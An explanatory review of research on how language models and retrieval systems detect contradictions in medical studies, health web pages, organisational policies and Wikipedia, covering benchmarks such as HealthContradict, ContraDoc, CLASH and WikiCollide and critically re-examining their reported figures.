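A systematic review takes time and covers only the studies available when it was written. A program that detects conflicts between new claims and old ones could help researchers see which reviews need updating, or which questions need a review. Sosa and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use such a program to find studies that dispute a drug's benefits before approving the drug.

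The reviewers then have to check how each study was carried out, decide which studies are comparable, and combine their results, none of which the program has done. A contradiction label would be the same whichever trial was larger, but a common method for combining results weights each one by 1/(standard error)², so a trial with ten times as many patients counts about ten times as much. If a small trial finds a death rate 2 percentage points higher with a drug and a trial ten times larger finds it 5 points lower, the combined estimate is (10 × 5 − 1 × 2)/11, or about 4.4 points lower.

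Counting the papers on each side doesn't show which side is right either. The count for remdesivir was 19 papers to one, but the 19 included the computer model and the monkey study, which cannot show that patients benefit. Many papers may also share a flaw, as the copied statements about Ardolan did.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested whether language models could decide such disputes from the abstracts. They used 780 unexplained conflicts in which human reviewers had judged one conclusion better supported. Eight models matched the reviewers in only 4.1% to 33.9% of cases, even when told that the conflict was real and that they should choose a side. In 69% of the failures, the model expressed no preference.

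The team treats this hedging as a fault, but it may sometimes be the better answer, because the reviewers also based their choices on a few abstracts. In one case, some rat studies report that the hormone ANP stimulates renin release and others report that it inhibits release, and the reviewers chose inhibition. The team also ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best performer, with minimal reasoning, so both might do better with more reasoning.

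### HealthContradict: conflicting documents with a known answer

The cardiovascular and COVID-19 collections contain no evidence about which claim is correct. By contrast, each of the 920 test items in *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) has a health question, two web documents that take opposite sides, and a yes/no answer from outside those documents that is backed by scientific evidence.

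The material comes from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Its health misinformation contests for 2019, 2021 and 2022 had 130 questions, and assessors had judged what each web page said about the treatment. The researchers left out the 2020 contest, which dealt with COVID-19. They kept the 81 questions for which they could pair a supporting page with an opposing one, using each page only once.

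A document counts as "correct" if its conclusion matches the scientific answer, even if its reasoning is poor. The answer to "Can coffee help you lose weight?" is yes, based on a study that found caffeine "might promote" weight loss. The correct document recommends green coffee, while the answer in the incorrect one is "Of Course Not!"

Each model answered yes or no under five conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models. Meditron3 is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra medical training.

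| Documents shown | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| Correct only | 97.5 | 95.5 | 91.1 | 70.0 |
| Incorrect only | 64.5 | 42.3 | 60.8 | 37.8 |
| Both, correct first | 94.5 | 83.3 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Both, incorrect first | 81.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 54.4 |

Always answering "no" would score 73.5%, so most of these results are less impressive than they look. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues write that all models did worse with conflicting documents than with none, but in their own figures GPT-4o did better with conflicting documents, in both document orders.

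Models given only the incorrect document were instructed to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that repeated the document's false conclusion was therefore following instructions and was consistent with its source, but its answer was scored as wrong. A high score in this condition means that the model often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the document.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, repeated the test with six open models, four of them newer. Average accuracy was 82.4% with no documents, 91.6% with the correct one and 42.5% with the incorrect one. With both, accuracy was about the same as with none (82.5%) when the correct document came first, but lower (71.4%) when it came second. Reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. These are small models, and the strongest systems of late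 2026 may handle conflicting documents much better.

The repeat also weakens the original conclusion that medical training helps models resist false documents. Meditron3's lead over Llama 3.1 with the incorrect document shrank from 23.0 percentage points to 8.6. Even in the original test, a second medically trained model, based on Qwen2.5, did worse with the incorrect document than the general model it came from.

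Han and colleagues also let the models decline some questions. They trained a program to estimate, from a model's confidence and the text of the question and documents, whether an answer was likely to be confidently wrong. When the models were given both documents, with the incorrect one first, and answered only about half the questions, using this estimate alongside confidence raised accuracy by 10.4 points over using confidence alone. Training the program required answers already known to be right or wrong.

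## CLASH: conflicting rules in an organisation's documents

Two drug trials can disagree because they studied different patients, but two sentences in the same news story more likely disagree because the writer made a mistake. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) presents a collection of self-contradictory documents created by deliberately inserting such mistakes.

### Contradictions inside one document

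ContraDoc has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without. They are news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, up to about 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The team made the contradictory ones in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picks several statements in a document and writes a contradiction of each, plus a second version in different words.
2. A program inserts one of these into the document or puts it in place of the original statement.
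3. Other programs discard the result if the text has become noticeably less fluent.
4. Two annotators see the original and new sentences highlighted, confirm that the document now contradicts itself, and record the type of contradiction.

The final set has 178 documents with an inserted sentence and 271 with a replaced one. A document can have several types, so the counts below add up to more than 449. The last column shows how often GPT-4 included the planted sentence among five sentences it suspected, after being told that the document contained a contradiction.

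| Type | Example | Documents | Found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Zully donated her kidney / never donated it | 87 | 85.1% |
| Numeric | All donors are 20 to 45 / one donor is 70 | 65 | 87.7% |
| Content | She gave it to a stranger / to a close friend | 288 | 74.7% |
| Opinion | A doctor praises a project / dislikes it | 101 | 61.4% |
| Emotion | Rescuers search worriedly / happily | 86 | 50.0% |
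| Relation | Jane and Tom are married / are siblings | 25 | 72.0% |
| Factual | A road is in New York / in California | 54 | 66.7% |
| Cause | I slam the door / it then opens | 36 | 55.6% |

ContraDoc's "factual" type of contradiction does not belong with its other types. ContraDoc defines it as one that requires knowledge of the world to confirm, and a later paper that uses the dataset describes it as disagreement with outside facts. A document that places a Californian road in New York throughout is wrong, but it does not contradict itself. The road example is an internal contradiction only if the document contains both sentences, and replacing a statement can remove one of them.

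When given one of two conflicting sentences, GPT-4 found the other 77% of the time, but it caught only 8% of the contradictory documents when asked simply whether a document contained a contradiction. People also struggled when neither sentence was highlighted. In a test with 75 contradictory documents, annotators identified the planted sentence in 20, and GPT-4 did so in 26.

### Finding the evidence

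An editor needs to know which sentences to fix, not just that a document contains an inconsistency. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the sentences that a model quotes as evidence. Precision is the share of quoted sentences that were planted, and a "hit" requires the model to quote every planted sentence.

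Their method, redact-and-retry, asks a model for contradictory sentences, deletes the ones it quotes, and asks again until it finds no more. A final step, the filter, shows the model everything it has quoted and asks it to keep only the sentences that are truly inconsistent. The team also joined ContraDoc documents in pairs, so that each new document had two planted sentences. These are the results for GPT-4o:

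| Method | Hits, one planted sentence | Sentences quoted | Hits, two planted sentences | Sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 53.6% | 2.1 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Redact and retry | 63.4% | 6.4 | 35.1% | 7.9 |
| Redact, retry and filter | 57.1% | 2.3 | 5.4% | 2.5 |

Tan and colleagues recommend the filtered version because its lists are short, but the filter removes most of what the retries gain. One possible reason is that the filter shows the model only the quoted sentences, without the surrounding document.

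ContraDoc's answer key contains only the planted sentence, so a model that quotes both halves of one contradiction gets a precision of 50%. The filtered method's average precision of 38% on documents it correctly flagged is therefore better than it looks. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, which may need less help.

### Rules that nobody can follow together

This problem is harder for organisations, because different people revise the handbooks, regulations and contracts at different times. *CLASH* (Abdullah As Sami, Youjian Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a whole collection of policies for clauses that conflict. The system treats two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no single course of action satisfies both.

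Let S(a) be the situations that clause a covers, and let A(a, s) be the actions that comply with it in situation s. Clauses a and b conflict if there is an s in both S(a) and S(b) for which A(a, s) ∩ A(b, s) = ∅. For example, two clauses conflict if they give different officials the final decision on the same request. A leave rule for faculty does not conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both.

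This definition works better for duties than for permissions. If one clause allows a company to keep a copy of a document and another requires it to return all copies, a company that returns everything breaks neither rule. The CLASH benchmarks still count such pairs as conflicts, which is reasonable because one clause permits what the other forbids.

### The number of pairs

Each of n clauses can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. Doubling the number of clauses therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The paper reports "over 1.5 million" pairs for 1,700 clauses, which is slightly too high, since 1,700 clauses make 1,444,150 pairs. The figure fits its local-government collection, whose 1,755 clauses make 1,539,135 pairs.

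A person who spent ten seconds on each of those 1.5 million pairs would need about two years of full-time work. GPT-5.1 checked 490 pairs in 73 seconds, and at that rate it would finish all 1.5 million in under three days. False alarms would then be the bigger problem. If the model wrongly confirmed a conflict in only one pair in a thousand, it would report about 1,500 false conflicts in a collection where the team had planted 100 real ones.

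Some conflicts involve more than two texts. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) includes "conditional" contradictions, in which two documents conflict only because of a third. For example, one rule might require visitors to wear a blue badge, another might require everyone in the laboratory to wear a red one, and a third might forbid wearing two badges. Any two of these rules are compatible, but a visitor to the laboratory cannot obey all three. CLASH compares only pairs of clauses. With 1,755 clauses, comparing every triple would mean checking about 900 million combinations.

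### Retrieval, then verification

CLASH first narrows the pairs down to a few hundred candidates, then examines each candidate closely.

1. A program splits the policies into clauses, roughly one per sentence.
2. A language model writes a sentence of context for each clause, using a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might gain a note that it concerns vacation leave.
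3. An embedding model turns each clause and its note into a list of 768 numbers, so that clauses with similar meanings have similar lists. A search finds the 50 nearest neighbours of each clause.
4. A language model invents a clause that would contradict the original. The program ranks the neighbours by their average similarity to the original and to this invented opposite, and keeps the top 25.
5. GPT-5 mini screens the remaining pairs and keeps any that might plausibly conflict.
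6. A second model reads each surviving pair together with the five clauses before and after each clause in its source document, and gives a verdict.

Step 4 helps because a search for similar meanings finds clauses on the same topic but can rank the conflicting one too low. In the local-government collection, steps 3 and 4 cut 1.5 million pairs to about 31,000, and step 5 cut those to 490, which included 92 of the 100 planted conflicts. The verifier could not detect the other eight because the earlier steps had removed them.

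### Scores and baselines

The team tested CLASH on two sets of personnel policies and one set of non-disclosure agreements. For the policies, they wrote conflicting clauses and planted them in real documents. The agreements came from ContractNLI, an older dataset in which people had compared contracts with a fixed list of statements, for example that the recipient may keep some confidential information. The table gives the best F1 for CLASH and for an NLI model.

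| Collection | Documents | Conflicts | CLASH | NLI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | 100 | 100, planted | 0.840 | 0.611 |
| University of South Florida | 43 | 50, planted | 0.869 | 0.469 |
| Non-disclosure agreements | 52 | 409, labelled by people | 0.921 | 0.335 |

According to the paper's abstract, NLI and whole-document prompting reach "at most .340", but in the paper's results this holds for NLI only on the non-disclosure agreements. CLASH beats the NLI model on every collection, though by 0.23 rather than 0.50 on the local-government policies. On the two policy collections, the NLI model replaced only the final verifier, so it also benefited from CLASH's retrieval.

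In whole-document prompting, a model reads one policy at a time and lists its internal contradictions. This method found over 90% of the contradictions, but fewer than 14% of those it reported were correct, giving an F1 of 0.201 to 0.232. CLASH achieved an F1 of 0.640 to 0.809 on the same internal contradictions.

CLASH's precision figures leave out one kind of error. The system can pair a planted clause with a real clause other than its intended partner, and Sami and colleagues count such a pair as neither right nor wrong. Of the 490 local-government candidates, 184 were counted as neither. Someone using the system on real policies would have to read every pair it reported, including these.

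In the local-government policies, the verifiers found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between two documents, which are the hardest for people to spot.

### Why context helps

Policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Read alone, the general rule seems to contradict a more lenient clause elsewhere, but the exception may show that the two agree. Neighbouring clauses can also show that a rule covers only faculty or only temporary staff.

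GPT-5.1 raised 29 false alarms when it was given local-government clauses without the surrounding clauses. With them, it raised 5, and the number of planted conflicts it found fell only from 81 to 76. On the university's regulations, adding the surrounding clauses cut its false alarms from 29 to 6, and it still found 43 of the 50 conflicts. Llama 4 Maverick benefited less on those regulations, where its false alarms fell only from 46 to 44.

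Context had a less consistent effect on retrieval. The explanatory sentence raised the share of university conflicts with a correct match in the top 20 results from 74% to 98%. It raised the share for local-government policies only from 80% to 81%, and the invented opposites then raised it to 88%.

The verifier performed worse when it could search for more information, scoring 0.690 on the local-government policies and 0.731 on the university's. The team suggests that the extra searches brought in unrelated text, which the model used to explain away real conflicts.

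### Five conflicts that nobody planted

The team also looked for conflicts in the original policies, including 27 volumes of US Defense Department rules on civilian staff. Four language models voted on each possible conflict, and the researchers compared those that passed the vote with the source documents and confirmed five.

| Source | One rule | Another rule |
|---|---|---|
| University | Report discrimination on the Equal Opportunity Report Form | Use the Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form |
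| University | Staff without permanent status cannot file a grievance over dismissal | They can file one if the university misapplies a regulation |
| University | Only employees in pay status can receive a pay increase | Employees back from unpaid leave get the mandatory increases they missed |
| Defense Department | A bonus requires a "Fully Successful" rating | It requires "Achieved Expectations", with every element met |
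| Defense Department | People on a re-employment list come before military spouses | A manager must select a military spouse who is among the best qualified |

The last conflict fits the definition best because the manager cannot obey both rules if one candidate from each group applies for a single job. Others are less clear, because an employee could file both discrimination forms. Similarly, someone back from unpaid leave is presumably in pay status again and could receive the missed increases without breaking either rule. These passages still need rewriting because they would confuse the people who apply them, but a lawyer might not call all of them contradictions.

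The Defense Department volumes have 750 pages and 2,449 clauses, which form almost 3 million pairs. CLASH and the vote reduced these to few enough candidates for people to check. Nobody knows how many conflicts they missed, because there is no complete list of the conflicts in these documents.

### Benchmarks with invented conflicts

Researchers usually test systems that detect conflicting rules by planting conflicts in documents. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of regulatory conflicts, which found that 87% of the cases were synthetic. Planting the conflicts gives researchers an answer key without anyone having to read every pair of clauses.

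*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) also uses invented documents. An earlier version, ContraGen, covered business documents in general. For LegalWiz, a language model wrote 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company. It then picked a firm, specific sentence, wrote a direct contradiction, and blended it into the same document or another one. Human reviewers noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases.

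The best LegalWiz detector combines an NLI model with GPT-4o and follows the more confident one when they disagree. Its F1 was 89.5% for contradictions within a document and 70.9% for contradictions between documents. These scores are probably too high, because the test set included only planted contradictions and pairs that at least one detector had flagged. An accidental contradiction that every detector missed would not lower any detector's score.

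The instructions for writing LegalWiz's contradictions forbid words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes". These words are common in real policies, and whether two rules conflict often depends on them. Some of the labels are also questionable under CLASH's definition. In one LegalWiz example, one document commits a company to submitting compliance reports by 30 March and another by 15 April. The human label is "contradiction", but a company that reports by 30 March meets both deadlines.

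Benchmarks that plant conflicts also assume that the original documents had none. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used language models to add flaws to more than 7,500 real contracts, then asked other models whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On one of the two sources of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered contracts, but only about half of its flags were correct, so it flagged the untouched originals about as often. The model may have flagged contracts too readily. It may also have found real defects in some of the originals, which the benchmark would count as false positives.

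Results on unaltered documents are much less encouraging. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) reports a test on ten real privacy policies. Across all prompts, the language models reported 120 contradictions, of which people confirmed 18. The best combination of model and prompt was right 26.3% of the time, and two older tools built for the task found no real contradictions. The sample is small, but a company's lawyers would have had to reject several false reports for each real one.

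### Settling a conflict between rules

Suppose one page of the hospital's files gives the senior nurse the final say over Ardolan doses, and another gives it to the pharmacist. A checker can find this conflict without knowing anything about the drug, though it does need to know how to read the rules, such as whether two job titles refer to the same person. It doesn't need to find out which rule is true, because neither is a claim about the world. Both rules are in force until someone with authority over them changes one.

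The hospital's managers can decide who approves a dose, but they would need evidence about the drug to choose between the 40 mg and 60 mg limits, because their decision doesn't affect whether 60 mg is safe. A researcher comparing drug trials or a fact-checker facing sources that disagree would need such evidence too.

When rules conflict, lawyers usually prefer a higher authority's rule to a lower one's, a later rule to an earlier one, and a specific rule to a general one. A program could apply these conventions if it knew each document's date and issuer, but they can support different rules, as when a new departmental policy conflicts with an older regulation from the university's board. Someone then has to decide which rule applies, and should also correct the other document so that the next reader does not follow it.

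Sometimes an outside source does settle the conflict. Mantravadi and colleagues give the example of two clauses that require 30 and 90 days' notice to end a contract. A law requiring 90 days would decide between them, but without one, the organisation has to choose.

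## WikiCollide: contradictions across Wikipedia

When two dates in Wikipedia conflict, editors have to look up the right one, whereas an organisation can simply choose between two of its own conflicting rules. Editors also have to notice the conflict first, which is difficult when the two statements are in different articles by different people. Semnani and colleagues built a program called CLAIRE that searches the English Wikipedia for such conflicts. They used it to estimate how common the conflicts are and to build a benchmark, WikiCollide.

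### Searching on after the first supporting passage

Let C be the corpus, f an atomic fact from one of its documents, and E any set of documents in C.

- In fact verification, as in FEVER, a program looks for any E that supports or refutes f, and can stop when it finds one.
- In corpus-level inconsistency detection, f is inconsistent if NLI(E, f) = "refutes" for some E, and consistent only if this holds for no E in the whole corpus.

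The paper's example, from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also uses Wikipedia's tables, is the claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A fact-checking program that finds a passage with the date 1515 can answer "supported" and stop. If it kept searching, it would find the article "Duke of Châtellerault", whose infobox (the summary table beside the text) dated the title to 1492, 23 years too early. Bayer's *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (2025), a review of the paper for *The Signpost*, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, found the infobox still uncorrected. Surf Wiki's copy of the article, *Duke of Châtellerault*, has 1492 in the infobox and 1515 in the first sentence, so the article apparently contradicted itself too.

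Under the definition, both dates are inconsistent, including the correct one. The label means only that an editor should consult the original sources.

E can also contain several documents that conflict with a fact only when read together. The article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another article says that this sentence comes from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates the sentence from that tomb to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. A program that compares the fact with one passage at a time would miss the contradiction.

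### How CLAIRE works

CLAIRE gives a language model a fact, the paragraph it came from and up to ten steps. At each step the model chooses an action:

- Search: it asks a question and receives 15 passages from Wikipedia. Its instructions tell it to continue even if it finds support for the fact.
- Clarify: it asks about people, places or events with similar names. The system retrieves ten passages, and a language model explains how the entities differ.
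- Explain: it asks a language model for background on an unfamiliar subject, such as the tie-break rules in tennis.

A verifier, which is also a language model, then reads everything and gives the fact an inconsistency score from 0 to 1. Its instructions include worked examples. If the fact is that Thailand's capital is Bangkok and a passage names Phuket instead, the score should be 0.8 to 0.9. If the passage names Krung Thep Maha Nakhon, the Thai name for Bangkok, the score should be 0.2 to 0.4, or 0 if a clarification has established that the two names refer to the same city.

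CLAIRE uses outside knowledge because "explain" draws on what a model learned in training. The verifier may use clarifications to work out what a statement refers to, but not as evidence for or against it. Background knowledge played the same role in the Mozart example, where a checker had to know that a person has only one birthplace. CLAIRE's F1 was highest with both "clarify" and "explain".

### A trial with eight editors

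The team put CLAIRE into a browser extension that highlights suspect statements on a Wikipedia page and links to the conflicting passages. Eight editors tried it, each with at least 200 edits and more than a year of activity. In random order, each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension and no other search tool, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots.

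The eight participants found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension, and seven reported more confidence in finding them. But the group was small, and the paper gives only the ratio, not the counts. The researchers also chose articles that they knew contained several inconsistencies. On an ordinary article, false alarms would make up more of what an editor sees.

One editor said that finding other articles that covered the same ground was among the harder parts of working without the tool. Another was impressed to see 126 inconsistencies listed for one page. A third felt "very annoyed every time it was wrong". In one case, CLAIRE treated Palladian architecture as incompatible with Georgian and Renaissance Revival, so it flagged a whole list of American buildings influenced by the Palladian style.

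### From 23 facts to 3.3% of Wikipedia

To estimate how common contradictions are, the team drew 700 atomic facts at random from Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 were inconsistent. The estimated share is p = 23/700, or 3.3%. The margin of error at 99% confidence is

2.576 × √(p(1 − p)/700) = 1.7 percentage points,

which gives a range of 1.6% to 5.0%. The paper converts this to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts, which implies about 2.4 billion facts in total.

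The estimate is a lower bound because nobody searched for contradictions to the 656 facts that CLAIRE did not flag. CLAIRE checks each fact against a limited number of passages and can misjudge them. Its instructions also exclude the article that the fact came from, so it would miss a contradiction between an infobox and its own article unless another article also contradicted the infobox.

However, "at least 3.3%" is too strong. It allows for contradictions that CLAIRE missed but not for sampling error, and a different 700 facts could have given a lower figure. It is safer to say that the share is very probably at least 1.6%. The "at least 80 million" in the title of Bayer's review is too strong for the same reason, since it corresponds to the middle of the range. The 3.3% is also not the share of facts that are false, because a contradiction usually involves at least one true statement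 as well as a false one.

CLAIRE would also leave people with many flags to check. In the sample, 21 of its 44 flags were not confirmed. At the same rates, it would raise about 150 million flags across all 2.4 billion facts, and nearly half would be false alarms.

### The rates for history and mathematics

The paper also reports much higher rates for particular subjects, including 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These can't be shares of confirmed contradictions, because all ten subjects have rates above the overall rate of 3.3%, and an average can't be lower than all the figures it averages.

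The chart in the paper's appendix labels the subject figures as percentages of "potentially inconsistent" claims, meaning claims that people had not yet confirmed as inconsistent. But even the share CLAIRE flagged in the random sample was only 6.3%, while nine of the ten subjects are at 9.4% or higher. Perhaps a looser filter produced the subject figures, or many of the sampled facts belonged to none of the ten subjects.

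The appendix raises another doubt, because two of its examples look like checks against outside knowledge. The paper contrasts a claim that the Ottoman Empire first developed explosive shells for naval warfare in 1640 with "historical records", and a claim that London's population doubled between 1800 and 1820 with population estimates. It cites no conflicting Wikipedia statement for either. The figures may still mean that history attracts more suspicion than mathematics, but they don't establish that Wikipedia contradicts 17.7% of history facts.

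### Building WikiCollide

A random sample yields few contradictions, so to select facts for the benchmark, the team started from a list of about 50,000 "vital" articles that editors prioritize for improvement.

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Draw short blocks of text from vital articles | 10,000 blocks |
| Have GPT-4o split them into atomic facts | 89,300 facts |
| Keep facts that a simple search and GPT-4o mini find suspicious | 1,880 |
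| Have people remove facts that misstate their source paragraph | 955 |

People then judged 331 of the 955 facts (34.7%) inconsistent and 624 consistent. Bayer points out that the dataset does not represent Wikipedia as a whole, because the selection favoured suspicious facts.

If the 3.3% estimate held for the 89,300 facts, about 2,900 of them would be inconsistent, but the filter passed only 1,880 and people confirmed 331. Vital articles may be more consistent than the rest of Wikipedia because editors watch them closely. Alternatively, the filter may have missed many conflicts, although the team describes it as having high recall. In that case, WikiCollide contains mainly contradictions that a simple search can find, and scores on it are higher than they would be across all of Wikipedia's contradictions.

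The researchers and 17 crowd workers with graduate degrees labeled the facts, spending an average of 6.5 minutes on each. They read the passages CLAIRE had found and two arguments by GPT-4o, one for each possible label. An "inconsistent" label comes with evidence that anyone can inspect, while a "consistent" label means that the annotator saw no contradiction in the passages reviewed, 21 on average. If a better program found a contradiction the annotators had not seen, the benchmark would count its answer as wrong.

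Over half of the confirmed conflicts concern numbers:

| Type of conflict | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by more than one unit | 31.7% |
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Logical conflict, such as a direct denial | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or the order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person, organisation or place | 6.0% |
| Classification | 2.1% |
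| Location | 1.2% |

One of the larger numerical conflicts concerns the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. The article on Oscar Niemeyer gives Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. A checker has to subtract the dates to find the contradiction. The differences of one unit often involve years, and some are debatable. The hieroglyphs example is one of these, although one of the articles that contradict it allows for either century.

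### Scores on the benchmark

The team compared CLAIRE with two simpler systems that search only once. One gives a single verdict on all the passages, and the other judges each separately. All three used GPT-4o. The last row is for a program that always answers "consistent".

| System | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| One search, one verdict | 69.0% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
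| One search, each passage judged separately | 67.0% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Always "consistent" | 59.0% | 0% | 50% |

CLAIRE has the best AUROC but the lowest F1 of the three working systems. Its 2.1-point lead in AUROC is about as large as the standard error of a single score on 478 test facts. It had a similar lead on the validation half, so the advantage may be real, but these results are weak evidence that ten search steps work better than one.

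The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The GPT-4o version is from November 2024, and the team also tried o3-mini and Llama 3.1 on the validation half. With o3-mini, CLAIRE's accuracy hardly changed, but its AUROC fell from 80.9% to 68.1%. o3-mini scored most facts close to 0 or 1, which left little basis for ranking them. That makes the scores less useful to editors, who would want to check the most suspicious facts first. The 75.1% was the state of the art in 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

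### Pairs that only look contradictory

All the systems often confused people or things with the same name. They also flagged differences that a careful reader would accept. The pairs below come from the paper and its user study, except the fourth, which is invented.

| One statement | Another statement | Why both can be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Browning was born in 1859 | Jonathan Browning was born in 1805 | They are a son and his father |
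| A 5-cent fare in 1904 is worth \$2 in 2023 money | It is worth \$1.70 | The first figure may be rounded |
| The album is "DoriMusu 1" | The album is "Dreams 1" | One title translates the other |
| The town has 40,000 people | The town has 46,000 people | The counts are from different years |
| Alice believes the Earth is flat | Bob believes the Earth is round | Both report beliefs |
| Chrysoberyl is Al₂BeO₄ | Chrysoberyl is BeAl₂O₄ | Chemists list the elements in different orders |
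| The building is Palladian | The building is Georgian | A building can be both |

Splitting text into atomic facts makes some of these mistakes more likely. For example, "the town has 40,000 people" may lose its date when a program extracts it from a paragraph about the 1990 census. To reduce this problem, CLAIRE gives the verifier the original paragraph, and CLASH similarly provides neighbouring clauses.

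CLAIRE's instructions may cause some of the false alarms about translations. In one worked example, a Korean song appears as "Song is Universal" in one place and "Universal Song" in another. The example describes these as probably the same song, but still has the verifier give a score of about 0.8. By contrast, the paper's error analysis treats the two titles of the Japanese album as acceptable variants that a system should not flag.

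Other pairs have no clear answer. If one article gives a population of 4.8 million and another gives 5 million, whether they contradict each other depends on how much rounding the reader allows. The annotators had written rules for such cases, so the dataset's labels depend partly on how much rounding the team accepted. The 3.3% does too, if the same rules applied there. Two articles may also disagree because historians' or scientists' views changed and each article reports a view that was held at some point.

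### What contradictions do to other benchmarks

Many benchmarks treat Wikipedia as the source of correct answers. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. They also turned each question and answer from AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, into a statement and found conflicts for 4.0% of these statements.

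FEVEROUS may have a higher rate of contradictions than Wikipedia as a whole because one claim can combine several facts. If each fact had a 3.3% chance of being contradicted, independently of the others, a claim with two facts would have a 6.5% chance.

The label of a contradicted claim depends on which page the annotator read. In the Châtellerault example, a program that retrieves the infobox has real evidence against the date 1515, but the benchmark would mark "refuted" as wrong. If the annotator had started from the infobox, they could have written a claim with the date 1492, and the benchmark would have counted "supported" as correct even though the claim is false.

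This limits how high a program can reliably score. Suppose a program judges evidence perfectly but stops at the first relevant page, and is equally likely to find either side of a conflict. It would get half the contradicted claims wrong, losing between three and four points on the supported claims. A gap of a point or two between leading programs may therefore come from which pages they retrieved. The team did not report a rate for claims labelled "refuted", which could have the same problem.

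The paper's margins of error, 0.5 points for FEVEROUS and 1.1 for AmbigQA, may be too small. The paper does not give the number of examples tested, but it describes the method as the same one used for Wikipedia, which requires at least 664. With 664 claims, the margin for FEVEROUS at 99% confidence would be about 2.6 points. A margin of 0.5 would require about 18,000 claims, and people would have had to confirm about 1,300 contradictions.

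### Conflicts that editors had already tagged

Two earlier projects also studied real contradictions in Wikipedia. *WikiContradiction* (Hsu et al., 2021) looks for articles that contradict themselves, so it doesn't have to search other articles. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale et al., 2024) starts from the warning tags that editors attach to inconsistent passages. Some of these tags mark conflicts between two articles.

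They examined 261 tags, found only 130 valid, and used these to write 253 questions, each with two passages that lead to different answers. For example, the article on the liqueur Chartreuse says in one place that three monks know the recipe and in another that two do. Finding the contradiction in a second example takes arithmetic. One passage about the sinking of the *Lusitania* gives 761 survivors, while another says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which leaves 764. The passages also disagree about how many people were aboard, since the first lists 1,266 passengers and 696 crew, a total of 1,962.

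Unlike WikiCollide, WikiContradict gives a language model two conflicting passages and a question. The response counts as correct only if it reports both answers and makes clear that they conflict. This avoids the problem in FEVEROUS, where a program has to pick a side. Llama 3 (70B), the best model in the team's human evaluation, responded correctly to 10.4% of questions with ordinary instructions and 43.8% when told to reflect any contradictions in the text. Most of the gain came from conflicts that the passages state openly. These results are for models from early 2024, and newer ones should do much better.

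Semnani and colleagues object that editors have since resolved many of the tagged conflicts, so the tags are no longer reliable labels. That is a good reason not to use the tags alone, but it matters less for WikiContradict's 253 questions, which come with copies of the conflicting passages. Their stronger objection is that WikiContradict includes no facts for which people searched for contradictions and found none, so it can't measure how often a program raises false alarms.

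### Wikipedia against Wikidata

Wikipedia has a sister project, Wikidata, that stores facts as links between items, for example from a film to its director. A database of this kind is called a knowledge graph. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, compared the two with a system called Kontrast:

1. Take a question that has an answer in a Wikipedia table, infobox or related text. They used 2,870 of these.
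2. Have a language model translate the question into a database query, and run it on Wikidata.
3. Compare the two answers by rule, and ask a second model to judge the unclear cases.

With their largest model, the answers differed in 61.4% of the cases where Wikidata returned a usable answer:

| Relation between the answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 38.6% |
| Wikidata more precise or complete | 11.3% |
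| Wikipedia more precise or complete | 9.4% |
| Correct at different times | 2.0% |
| Different answers | 38.7% |

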